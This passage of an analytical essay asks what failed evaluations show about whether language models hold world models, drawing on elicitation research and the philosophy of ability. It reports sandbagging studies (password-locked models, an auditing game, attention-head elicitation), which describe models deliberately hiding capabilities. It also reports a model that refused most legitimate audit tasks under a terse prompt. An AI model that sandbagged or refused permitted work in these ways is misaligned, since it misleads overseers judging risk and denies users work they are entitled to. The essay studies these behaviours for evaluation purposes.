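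Chess and noughts and crosses both require the system to keep track of a changing position over many turns of a conversation. The system that moved a queen over a knight may have known the rule but lost track of the knight. An evaluator could test this by writing out the full position before every move. If the illegal moves stopped, the problem was keeping track of the position. If they continued, the system was failing to apply the rules even when it was given the position.

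Drawing a dog has little in common with playing either game, so it is hard to think of one obstacle that would explain all of Marcus's examples. But the examples also concern different world models, and an extra leg on a dog is no evidence about how a system represents a chessboard. Together, they support the general claim that these systems did not reliably build and use models of what they were dealing with.

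That is close to what Marcus means, since he defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable representations. A system that calls Shearer British one day and American the next lacks a stable representation of him. But it sometimes gives the right answer, which suggests that it has the information. Marcus's evidence is therefore much better at showing that the system is unreliable than at showing that it has no world model.

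### What makes a failure more informative

One way to reduce the chance of a shared obstacle is to supply the world model and repeat the task. Lepori and colleagues did this by stating the grid's coordinates, and the simple learner in the orbit study served the same purpose. If the system succeeds once it has the layout in writing, it can understand the question and apply the rule. But this control does not rule out the most important possibility, that the system has the layout internally and cannot use it on the original task.

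A second control addresses that doubt by keeping the question format but asking about a layout the system certainly knows. The digits 1 to 9 on a telephone keypad form a three-by-three grid, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row. An evaluator can use the exact wording of the "apple" question to ask which digit is two cells below 1. If the system answers 7, and does as well on other known layouts that are not in the prompt, this kind of question does lead it to use a layout it holds internally. If it fails on the keypad too, its failure on the nine words is only weak evidence that a world model is missing.

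Suppose the evaluator tries twenty layouts that the system is known to have a model of, with ten questions on each, and the system uses its model for nineteen of them. That would justify setting u to about 0.95. With the earlier values of s and g, one failure would then lower the probability of a world model from 50% to 13%. Ten failures would lower it to about 5%, even if the system uses its model on either all ten questions or none. When u was 0.4, ten failures lowered it only to 37.5%.

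Twenty layouts are still a small sample. An evaluator who began by treating every value of u from 0 to 1 as equally likely should now expect u to be about 0.91, and ten failures would leave 8%. The known layouts also have to resemble the unknown one. A system may use the keypad layout, which it has seen thousands of times, more readily than a layout it has worked out from one long prompt.

Varying how an evaluator elicits answers is useful because no single method works on every model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, told several models to do badly on a general knowledge test and then tried to make them do well. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered a Mistral model's score from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who tried this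 only on Mistral might have concluded that worked examples were useless, or that the model knew very little.

### Recovering hidden skills by further training

Unlike a prompt, further training changes a system's weights. To test how well it brings out unused abilities, researchers need systems known to have an ability that they do not show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The models' performance with the password proved that they still had the skill, and the researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

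For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because an answer letter gives a model much less to learn from than a worked solution. Training on some of the subjects where performance was hidden often restored it on the others too. But training on a subject where performance had never been hidden helped little.

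The quality of the demonstrations mattered. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations outperformed that model but often remained well short of what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations but works only if the model sometimes produces good answers to reward. It recovered most of the hidden skill at coding. In mathematics, it did much worse when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never solved a problem.

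These experiments come close to measuring u for a test that includes further training, but only for skills that researchers hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such skills may be unusually easy to recover, because the locking trained the models to perform well on the task whenever the password appeared. In a small experiment, networks trained from the start to hide a skill needed two to four times as much data to recover it.

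Later work gives another reason for caution. Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods on models that hid their abilities. Some had a password lock, and others had been through "circuit breaking", a form of training that disrupts a model's internal states when certain material comes up. The accuracy that each method achieved was:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
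| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Further training of all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training a small set of extra weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

For the instruction-tuned model with a password lock, ordinary further training reached 18%, while five examples in the prompt reached 51%. An evaluator who relied on training alone would have badly underestimated the model's skill. For the circuit-broken base model, further training did better than the examples. Failure to recover a skill by further training therefore doesn't prove that the skill is absent, but it is stronger evidence if prompts and other forms of training have failed too.

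### Revealing a skill or teaching it

A system that succeeds after further training may have already had the world model, or the training may have taught it something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a system with a latent skill and a system without it can start from the same score and both improve with training.

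If a layout is arbitrary, we can calculate how much a demonstration could have taught the system. Nine words can fill a three-by-three grid in 362,880 ways. Suppose the evaluator trains a system on one demonstration, in which "cloud" is two cells below "apple". Those two words must be at the top and bottom of one of the three columns, and the other seven can go in any of the remaining cells, so 15,120 layouts are still possible. If the system now answers every other question about the grid correctly, it must have had the rest of the layout already. If it needed fifty demonstrations that together covered every pair of neighbours, it could have learned the whole layout from them.

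Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that extends this idea to tasks where nobody can count the possibilities. Before the system trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the right answer, which is a measure of how much that answer surprises it. They subtract the average number of bits that the fully trained system needs for a new example, and add up the differences:

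EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the cost of example i just before training on it, L is the average cost after all the training, and EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose a system starts by guessing among nine words, at 3.2 bits per answer, and ends at 0.2 bits. If one demonstration produces the whole improvement, the total excess over 0.2 bits is 3 bits. If the improvement takes a hundred demonstrations, averaging 1.7 bits each, the total excess is 150 bits. Picking out one layout from 362,880 takes about 18.5 bits, so the system could hardly learn the layout from 3 bits but could easily learn it from 150.

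A low total is less conclusive for general skills. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes eliminate many possible rules, so a system might learn a simple rule almost at once. A system may also improve quickly at first because it is learning the format of the answers. The measure helps distinguish teaching from revealing, but its interpretation depends on what the system could have learned from the examples.

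A more direct check is to train a comparable system that is known to lack the world model. If it improves as much as the system under test, the training is probably teaching the system something new rather than drawing out a model it already had. Such negative controls matter for prompts too, because a prompt may increase the number of right answers only by making the system answer more often.

In *Computation, not weight access*, for example, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to examine small networks that predicted deaths among simulated hospital patients. One network's training data under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, and Astra's task was to find the group whose predicted risk was wrong, or to repair the network. Under a one-sentence default instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that they had no definite answer. Under a longer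 instruction to make reasonable choices and give its best estimate, it declined none of 24.

The refusals were poor evidence of what Astra could do. With the longer instruction and only the network's weights in the prompt, it found the group in two of three runs, up from none before. It also raised no false alarms in three runs on a similar network trained on unbiased data, so the longer instruction had not just made it more willing to report something.

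Another prompt described the comparison that Astra should use to judge whether a group's risk was wrong. With this longer prompt, Astra again found the biased group in two of three runs, but it also reported a biased group in all three runs on the unbiased network. Without this negative control, the two prompts would have looked equally good. A change of prompt can raise g as well as u in the earlier formula, and only the negative control shows how much each one rose.

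With a calculation tool, Astra found the biased group in all six runs and raised one false alarm in six runs on the unbiased network. Liu and Yang recommend that evaluators report the instructions and tools they used, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and check every change in elicitation against negative controls.

### Decisions about risk

Developers use negative results to decide how many safeguards a new model needs. For this decision, it may not matter whether training teaches a dangerous skill or reveals one the model already had, because a user who can do the same training gets a model with the skill either way. Developers need to know what people with realistic access to the model could get it to do.

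*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, shows how different this question is from asking what a model is hiding. One team trained five language models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and probes, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming.

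The team then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored both underperforming models to their full ability. Training on other tests, where they had not been holding back, did not work, much as in the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues. But the demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. In the end, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

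If an honest model's score rises after training, the rise is a false alarm for anyone trying to detect concealment. But the higher score is the relevant one for judging risk if users can train the model too. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train their models on examples from a test before relying on its result. They caution that their method may work less well on a model that deliberately underperforms than on a password-locked one.

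The training examples also have to be good enough. Greenblatt and colleagues criticise a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous skills in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. In their own experiments, locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations often stayed below their full ability, so a low score in such an evaluation may result from weak demonstrations rather than a missing skill. The problem is worst for skills that no available person or model can demonstrate.

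A probability low enough to satisfy a scientist may still be too high for a decision about safety. Suppose that releasing a model with a dangerous skill would cause harm costing fifty times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are then worth installing whenever the probability that the model has the skill is above 2%. Ten failures with u at 0.95 leave that probability at about 5%, so the developer should still install them. To get below 2% from the same starting probability, the developer would need controls that justified a u above 0.98.

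The value of u depends on what kind of access people will have to the model. If users can only send prompts, the developer needs to know whether any reasonable prompt brings out the skill, and a thorough search by evaluators may be a fair guide. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model on demonstrations that the evaluators never had, and can keep trying for years after the evaluation. A developer who relied on a negative result to offer prompt-only access would therefore have to test the model again before publishing the weights.

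## Is a world model that is never used still a world model?

A developer who fears what users might draw out of a model assumes that a system can have something it does not show. One could object that this makes no sense for world models, because we call something a world model for what it lets a system do. On this view, if the layout of the nine words makes no difference to anything a language model writes, the model has no world model, and having one is the same as using one.

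The objection is stronger because a system can easily carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Similarly, a probe could read a layout from a network's internal states even if the network does not represent that layout.

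Yetman measures information by how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a list of internal numbers determines which of nine equally likely cells the counter is on, the list carries about 3.2 bits about the counter's position, even if no later layer reads it. The measure is symmetrical, so the position also carries about 3.2 bits about the list, but nobody would say that the counter represents the network.

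Yetman therefore adds three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour, and the internal state must play a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto that its owner can only use to soak up spilled milk fails the first condition, however accurate it is. Yetman claims only that the conditions are jointly sufficient for representation and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a layout that fails them might still be a representation.

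### Definitions in terms of use

Some researchers include use in their idea of a world model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, speaking of a "compressed, abstract, usable representation". Lepori and colleagues apply the term "in-context world model" only to something a system can construct from a prompt and then use in contexts unlike the one that produced it. They conclude that a set of inert representations "does not constitute an in-context world model".

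In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) judges models by the questions they let us answer. A map of the solar system can show how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, although nobody wrote that answer down in advance. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also show when the next eclipse will happen. Finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places would take a full physical simulation. Andreas concludes that being a model is a matter of degree, which depends on which questions the model lets us answer and how much work it leaves to the user.

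Whether an inert layout counts as a model by this standard depends on who the user is. The layout doesn't help the rest of the network answer any questions, but an experimenter with a probe could use it to answer every question about the grid. The objection therefore works only if the user has to be the rest of the network.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a more exact definition, and it supports the objection less than one might expect. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the data that the network receives about it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal states. These contain a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, satisfies

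g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the cell that the counter is on. To exclude trivial cases, they add that an equally simple function must not be able to read the description straight from the input or from the output.

This definition doesn't specify what the rest of the network does with its internal states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a network could keep a world model in one part of its states and compute its output entirely from another part. They would say this network contains a world model, but not a *causal* one.

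Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take their example of a causal model from a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed this unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. Li and colleagues consider unused representations scientifically uninteresting and useless for controlling a system, but their definition does not exclude them.

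### When would a system succeed if it tried?

If we accept that a world model has to do something, we still have to decide in which circumstances it must do it. Philosophers have long faced the same question about abilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", without assuming that language models have intentions. In their exact version, a model has a capability if there are background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

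One proposed test of whether an output was an attempt is to change the input in two ways. A change that matters to the task should alter the output, and a change that doesn't matter should not. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" was trying to add if its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 but stays the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt also contains an instruction to say 57 whatever the question, the model may give the right answer without trying to add, in which case it would also say 57 for 24 + 34.

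A system can attempt a task and fail. In the grid, replacing "apple" with "chair" should change the answer to the question about the word two cells below, but rewording the question should not. A system that names the word one cell below passes both checks, yet always gives the wrong answer. We could describe it as trying to go two cells down and failing, or as succeeding at going one cell down. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test is coarse, and that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model.

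The test also needs several variations to rule out luck. A system that picks one of the nine words at random for every prompt has an 8/9 chance of changing its answer after a relevant change and a 1/9 chance of repeating its answer after a rewording, so it appears to be trying about 10% of the time. With two rewordings, this falls to about 1%.

Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as the function that its weights and architecture determine. They count everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the way a program divides text into tokens and picks the next token, any hidden instructions from the developer, and any filter that blocks certain outputs. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, and suggest counting something as part of the model if evaluators keep it fixed in every evaluation.

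Failure under one prompt does not show that a model lacks a capability, because other conditions might bring it out. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing the model under several sets of conditions and discarding any outputs that were not attempts to answer. They count the model as having the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one of these sets. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right. It scored only 36%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. They advise caution if a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, since its capability may be much more limited than the one the evaluator had in mind.

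Harding and Sharadin are analysing capabilities, and a system can have a capability without a world model. They imagine a man called Kevin who distinguishes Ming vases from forgeries, and they allow that if he had memorised every Ming vase, we could fairly say he was able to detect forgeries. Block's conversation machine could be capable of answering questions about a grid in much the same way. But Harding and Sharadin's treatment of conditions also applies to world models. If a system must use a world model for it to count as one, the system can still use it in some contexts and not in others.

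### A tied swimmer and a packed glass

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, uses the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who watches a child drown because someone has tied him to a chair. Ben has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability to swim here and now, which is why we do not blame him for failing to save the child. J. L. Austin noted that "can" may refer to an ability, an opportunity, or both, so someone who says that Ben can swim and someone who says that he can't may both be right.

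An object can have a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, without ever showing it. As Jaster (2020) points out in *Agents' Abilities*, sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. A glass packed for a house move is still fragile, although it would survive a fall. The packing *masks* its fragility, which means that it stops the glass breaking without making it less breakable. Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to a model with a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and the filter together cannot produce such an output, but the model still has the general ability to produce one.

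The objection assumes that a world model that isn't used on one task is never used, but the system may still use it on another. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it operates only for some inputs, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. So even if we define world models entirely by their use, having one still differs from using it on a task, because having one depends on what happens across a range of contexts and using it depends on what happens in a single context.

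Even under a functional definition, a failed test does not justify inferring that a system has no world model. On such a definition, a system has a world model if it uses the model in at least one context. Failing one question does not rule out that the system uses the model in another context.

The definition raises the standard for showing that a world model is present, because a successful probe is no longer enough. Othello-GPT meets this standard, since editing its internal representation of the board changes its predictions to match the edit. The open models that learned a grid from a walk are a harder case, because they clearly encoded something about the layout but may have continued the walk by copying from earlier in the text. If so, someone who thinks a world model must be used could reasonably deny that they had one of the grid.

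Accounts of ability also differ on how wide the range of success must be. For Harding and Sharadin, one suitable set of conditions is enough, while Jaster requires success across a sufficient proportion of possible situations. A layout might affect a model's answers only when the prompt begins with one peculiar string of characters. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model would be capable of answering the questions, provided that the string did not contain the answers. On an account like Jaster's, it probably would not be, because it would fail in nearly every situation. A company that wants a reliable assistant has reason to prefer the stricter standard, but a safety evaluator has reason to prefer the looser one, because an attacker may need only one prompt.

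### Information that nothing brings into play

It is harder to decide whether a network has a world model when a probe can read the layout but no prompt or task ever makes the network use it. The comparison with the packed glass helps less here, because we can unpack a glass without changing it. If none of the network's later layers can read the layout, the network itself would have to change before it could use the layout.

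Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's basic definition, this layout would still be a world model, though not a causal one. Lepori and colleagues would not count it as a world model. By Andreas's standard, it would be a model only for someone who could read it from outside. It does not meet Yetman's conditions, but it may still be a representation, because the conditions may not all be necessary.

An account that defines ability as succeeding if one tried runs into trouble when trying is impossible. Kittle discusses an old example in which Larry is so averse to red sweets that he cannot try to take one from a bowl. Perhaps he would succeed if he tried, but it seems wrong to say he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin see the same problem in a model whose training has worked so well that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. We would want to say that the training had removed the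 ability, even if the model would succeed if it tried.

Their possible remedy comes from an account of human abilities by Mandelkern and colleagues. On this account, a model is able to do something only if there is an action available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would do that thing. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model gives a high probability to outputs that count as performing it. Kittle argues that this account does not escape the problem of the red sweets. Whether or not Kittle is right, a system gains no ability from information that can never affect its output.

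The possibility of further training makes it harder to define a world model that is never used. A linear probe is a small set of trained weights, and a developer could usually add similar weights to a later part of the network and train them to pass the layout on to the output. If every kind of training is allowed, almost nothing that a linear probe can read is permanently unused. Ruling out further training makes the category of unused world models much larger.

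Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights, so they count a model that has had further training as a different model. But they accept that if a model can do something after very little further training, that is indirect evidence that it could do it before. This is a sensible compromise for world models too, provided that the training did not supply the layout. If training on other grids led a system to answer questions about a grid that appeared only in the prompt, the system must have got that grid's layout from the prompt.

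In the limiting case, a probe finds the layout but no prompt reveals it. The two sides then disagree only about whether to call the layout a world model, and "encoded but inert" describes it without settling that question. The choice of word matters little in practice as long as nobody draws the wrong conclusion from it. Someone predicting what the system will write can ignore the layout, but a developer about to publish the weights cannot, because other people may train the system to use it.

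An evaluator could rarely establish that a system has a world model it never uses. That would require showing that the world model doesn't affect the output under any prompt, and a test tries only a few. Trying more prompts, or tracing what information the later layers use, can make it more plausible that the world model is never used.

### Can a defender excuse any failure?

Another worry is that the distinction makes claims about world models unfalsifiable. Whenever a system fails a task, someone defending such a claim can say that the system had the model but failed for another reason.

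Millière and Buckner recognise this danger and note that many cognitive scientists doubt whether competence and performance are as sharply separate as Chomsky's tradition holds. They report the concern that a supposed limit on performance needs independent empirical support, because otherwise people can invoke it just to save a theory from contrary evidence. They add that researchers rarely provide this support even for humans.

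There is plenty of other evidence, though, that some human capacities exist. Millière and Buckner note that the ability to understand other people's minds appears early in life, applies specifically to agents and can vary independently of general intelligence. They suggest that similar claims about language models may need evidence of this kind. But evidence that a capacity exists does not show what blocked it on a particular occasion, so anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle also needs evidence of the obstacle.

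The claim that a system has a world model but failed to use it is easier to test if its defender says what got in the way. Suppose the defender says that the format of a question leads the system to use its model only 10% of the time, and that a better format would raise this to 90%. As before, the system passes 90% of the time when it uses the model and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the probability that it has a model starts at 50%, a failure in the poor format lowers it only to 48%. On the defender's account, though, a system with the model would pass 82% of the time in the better format, so a failure there is much stronger evidence against its having one. After both failures, the probability is about 15%, assuming that the two results are otherwise independent.

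Lepori and colleagues' comparison of prompt formats largely provides the independent evidence needed. The researchers could add or remove the supposed obstacle, the interval between the walk and the answer. Their evidence that the models had encoded the layout came from internal measurements, so it did not depend on the scores it helped to explain. It is less clear why the interval caused problems.

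The same researchers tested other excuses for the failures and found them wrong or unimportant. The open models still failed with longer walks. The Gemini models might have needed more than the 5,000 tokens they were allowed for reasoning, but in early trials that limit made little difference to their performance. These results matter because a defender cannot excuse every failure.

Three language models failed the orbit puzzle that Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave them. They may have known Newton's law but not recognised that it applied, or they might equally have recognised the problem and made mistakes in the calculation. Their ability to state the law does not show which happened. Without a test that separates these explanations, someone who defends the models with the first is only making a plausible guess.

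A defender of the claim that a system has a world model could also refuse to say what stops the system from using it, or under what conditions the system would use it. No behavioural test could then count against the claim. Only a thorough search of the system's internal states could, and if the claim is as vague as "it understands the world", a researcher would not know what to look for.
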